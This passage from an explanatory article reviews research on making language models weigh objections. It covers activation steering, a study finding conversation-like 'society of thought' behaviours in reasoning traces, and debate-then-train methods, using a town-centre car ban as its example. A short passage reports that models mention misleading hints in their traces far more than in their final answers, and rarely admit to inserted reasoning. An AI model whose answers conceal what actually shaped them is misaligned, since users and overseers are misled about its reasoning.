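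The method addresses robustness but does little for comprehensiveness. It changes the probabilities behind one answer without making the model write an opposing case, so the councillor still wouldn't read about the delivery vans. It also requires access to the model's activations, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. According to Kim and Torr, it takes a fraction of the computation a debate does, although the model still has to compute several predictions for every token.

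### Reasoning traces that read like a conversation

All of these methods assume that a chain of thought is one line of reasoning in one voice. That assumption fits the models of 2022 better than it fits reasoning models, whose traces are full of questions, second thoughts and changes of plan. Kim and colleagues argue that these traces amount to a "society of thought", a simulated exchange among several perspectives, and that this exchange helps the models reason.

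The study compared two reasoning models with ordinary chat models built from the same base, pairing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B with Qwen2.5-32B. It collected traces on 8,262 problems in maths, science, logic and following instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four behaviours in each trace: asking and answering a question, shifting perspective, bringing perspectives into conflict, and reconciling conflicting views.

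Longer traces have more room for all four, so Kim and colleagues fitted a regression that adjusts for length:

$$Y_{ij}=\sum_m \beta_m\,\text{Model}_{m,ij}+\gamma\log(\text{Len}_{ij})+\alpha+\mu_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

$Y_{ij}$ is 1 if trace $j$ on problem $i$ shows the behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. The term $\mu_i$ ensures that the models are compared on the same problem, and $\gamma$ captures the effect of length. Each $\beta_m$ is then the difference between a model and its counterpart in the share of traces with the behaviour. In percentage points, the differences were:

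| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering a question | +34.5 | +45.9 |
| Shifting perspective | +21.3 | +37.8 |
| Conflict between perspectives | +1.2 (not significant) | +29.3 |
| Reconciling views | +19.1 | +34.4 |

Conflict is the behaviour closest to raising an objection, and DeepSeek-R1 did not differ from DeepSeek-V3 on this measure after adjusting for length. However, under a second set of categories, borrowed from research on human groups, DeepSeek-R1 was 16.2 points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to show "negative roles", though these include expressing uncertainty as well as disagreeing.

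Gemini also divided the traces into separate voices and described each one's personality and expertise. In a chemistry problem it found five, including a sceptical checker and one that recalled similar reactions. The voices in reasoning models differed more from one another than those in ordinary models, especially in how agreeable and anxious they seemed. To test the method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from 1,196 human debates. Gemini's estimates of the number of speakers correlated with the true numbers at 0.86.

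That test shows Gemini can separate real speakers, but it doesn't show that a trace contains separate speakers. Gemini's instructions were to treat words like "but" and "wait", or a move from calculating to checking, as possible signs of a new perspective. By that standard, one person who does a sum and then checks it could count as two voices. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether a trace is a simulated group or a single mind imagining one.

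### Does the conversation help?

To test whether these behaviours improve reasoning, Kim and colleagues altered the activations of a smaller model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of simpler features, and picked a feature that is active on expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". They then strengthened or weakened that feature while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target.

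Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%. Strengthening it also increased all four conversational behaviours, and the model checked its results against the target about six more times per puzzle. In one example, the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. Without the strengthened feature, it multiplied and divided by numbers it hadn't been given. With it, the model tried one idea after another until it found that $(46+54)+(52-77)=75$.

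The successful trace was also many times longer than the failed one, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they counted behaviours, but not when they reported accuracy. In their comparison, randomly chosen conversational features had an advantage of only 4.2 points over randomly chosen unrelated ones, so most of the 28-point gain seems to be particular to the surprise feature.

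Their training experiments provide better evidence. They trained a small base model, Qwen2.5-3B, by reinforcement learning on Countdown, rewarding only correct answers and the right format. Over 250 steps, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, and it questioned itself and contradicted earlier attempts more often, even though neither behavior was rewarded.

Before the same training, they fine-tuned other copies of the model on worked solutions. One copy learned from dialogues among two to four characters, and another from monologues solving the same problems. By step 40, the dialogue-tuned model reached 38%, the monologue-tuned model 28% and the model without fine-tuning 6%. Both sets of solutions had correct answers, so the format or style of the reasoning must account for the difference between 38% and 28%.

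With Qwen, the three models ended up at similar levels, so dialogue mainly sped up learning. With Llama 3.2 3B, the gap lasted longer, and at step 150 the dialogue-tuned model scored 40% while the monologue-tuned one scored about 18%. We can't be sure that the number of voices made the difference, because the dialogues also showed characters catching mistakes, as in the problem about common divisors, and a single voice could show that too.

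Kim and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to another subject. A model fine-tuned on Countdown dialogues learned more quickly than a model with no fine-tuning to judge whether political claims were true. They didn't include a monologue-tuned model in that comparison, so fine-tuning on any kind of worked solution might have had the same effect.

### Checks on a calculation and objections to a policy

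These experiments all used problems with known answers, and their definition of conflict is broad, covering both disagreement with another view and corrections such as "Wait, that can't be right". Such corrections are often real, since Boppana and colleagues found that they tend to accompany a shift in the model's belief. But noticing that a sum comes to 37 instead of 14 is different from noticing that a policy would send traffic past a school, because the arithmetic prompt states the target and the model can drop a failed attempt.

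The training results suggest that the difference matters. As Qwen learned Countdown, conflict became more common, but reconciliation hardly increased. There is little reason to combine two failed attempts at a puzzle, but in the town-centre debate the useful step was to combine both sides into a trial closure with exemptions.

One of the tasks, judging whether a typical person would say that somebody caused an event, is closer to a matter of opinion. Traces on this task averaged 4.6 conflicts, slightly more than on difficult geometry problems (4.1) and far more than on simple true-or-false logic (0.5). So conflict isn't confined to arithmetic. But the task still has an answer key, and the count doesn't show how many conflicts were substantial objections.

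A model advising on the car-free centre must also find the contrary facts itself. Thinking mode made Qwen3-32B better at accepting such facts in *DERELAB* but less likely to look for them in the number game.

An objection in the trace may also never reach the user. Kim and colleagues studied the traces and not the final answers. In Young's tests, models mentioned a misleading hint far more often in their traces than in their final answers, and objections could disappear in the same way. A user who wants to see them can ask directly:

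> After your recommendation, list the strongest objections you considered, then say which ones you could not answer and what evidence would change your mind.

In experiments by Hao and colleagues, models rarely admitted to the inserted reasoning, so the list may not match what happened in the trace. It would still give the councillor something to check.

### Training one model on debates

Another approach is to hold the debates in advance and train a single model on the results, so that it needs to generate only one answer per question. In *Debate, Train, Evolve*, Srivastava, Bi and colleagues (2025) did this without an answer key.

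The researchers found that agents in ordinary debates often copied a confident wrong answer, so they changed the instructions. Each agent must say why its own answer could be wrong, name a flaw in two peers' reasoning, and add at least one new reasoning step if it changes its answer. The debate stops when all the agents agree. If they still disagree after five rounds, a majority vote decides the answer.

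The software then removes the back-and-forth and keeps the final answer and the useful reasoning steps, such as those that at least two agents shared. Reinforcement learning trains the model to reach the same answer alone. For a question $x$ and an output $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=2\,[\,y=y^*\,]+0.5\,[\,\text{correct format}\,]+0.5\,e^{-|y|/120}$$

The first bracket is 1 if the model's answer matches $y^*$, the answer the debate settled on, and 0 otherwise. The last term rewards short outputs. If the debaters agree on a wrong answer, the model gets the same reward for repeating it.

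Srivastava and colleagues tested six models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Averaged over the six, the scores were:

| Test | One model before training | Three-agent debate | One model after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 80.8% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| Harder word problems (GSM-Plus) | 57.6% | 64.1% | 66.5% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 80.2% | 83.3% | 83.3% |

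A single trained model therefore matched or slightly beat the debate on average. The largest gain over the untrained model was 8.9 points on GSM-Plus, where all six models improved. Results were mixed on other benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 88.3% on GSM8K, and the smallest model lost almost a point on ARC-Challenge.

Training on debates about GSM8K also improved accuracy in other subjects. The models gained an average of 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge, and five of the six improved on CommonsenseQA. A second cycle of debate and training added little, and the smallest models lost accuracy. Making their sampling less random recovered up to 76% of that loss.

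Srivastava and colleagues compared their trained model with the untrained model and the debate, but not with a model trained in the same way on majority votes among independent answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from training on any answer that several samples agreed on. Comparing against the vote-trained model would be a fairer test of whether arguing added anything, because voting has often matched debate with less computation.

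The trained model also learns the debate's answers but not its objections, because the software removes the disagreement before training and shorter responses earn a higher reward. This works for a word problem, but for the town centre example, a developer would have to keep the objections in the training data and reward the model for raising good ones, which would require a way to score them.
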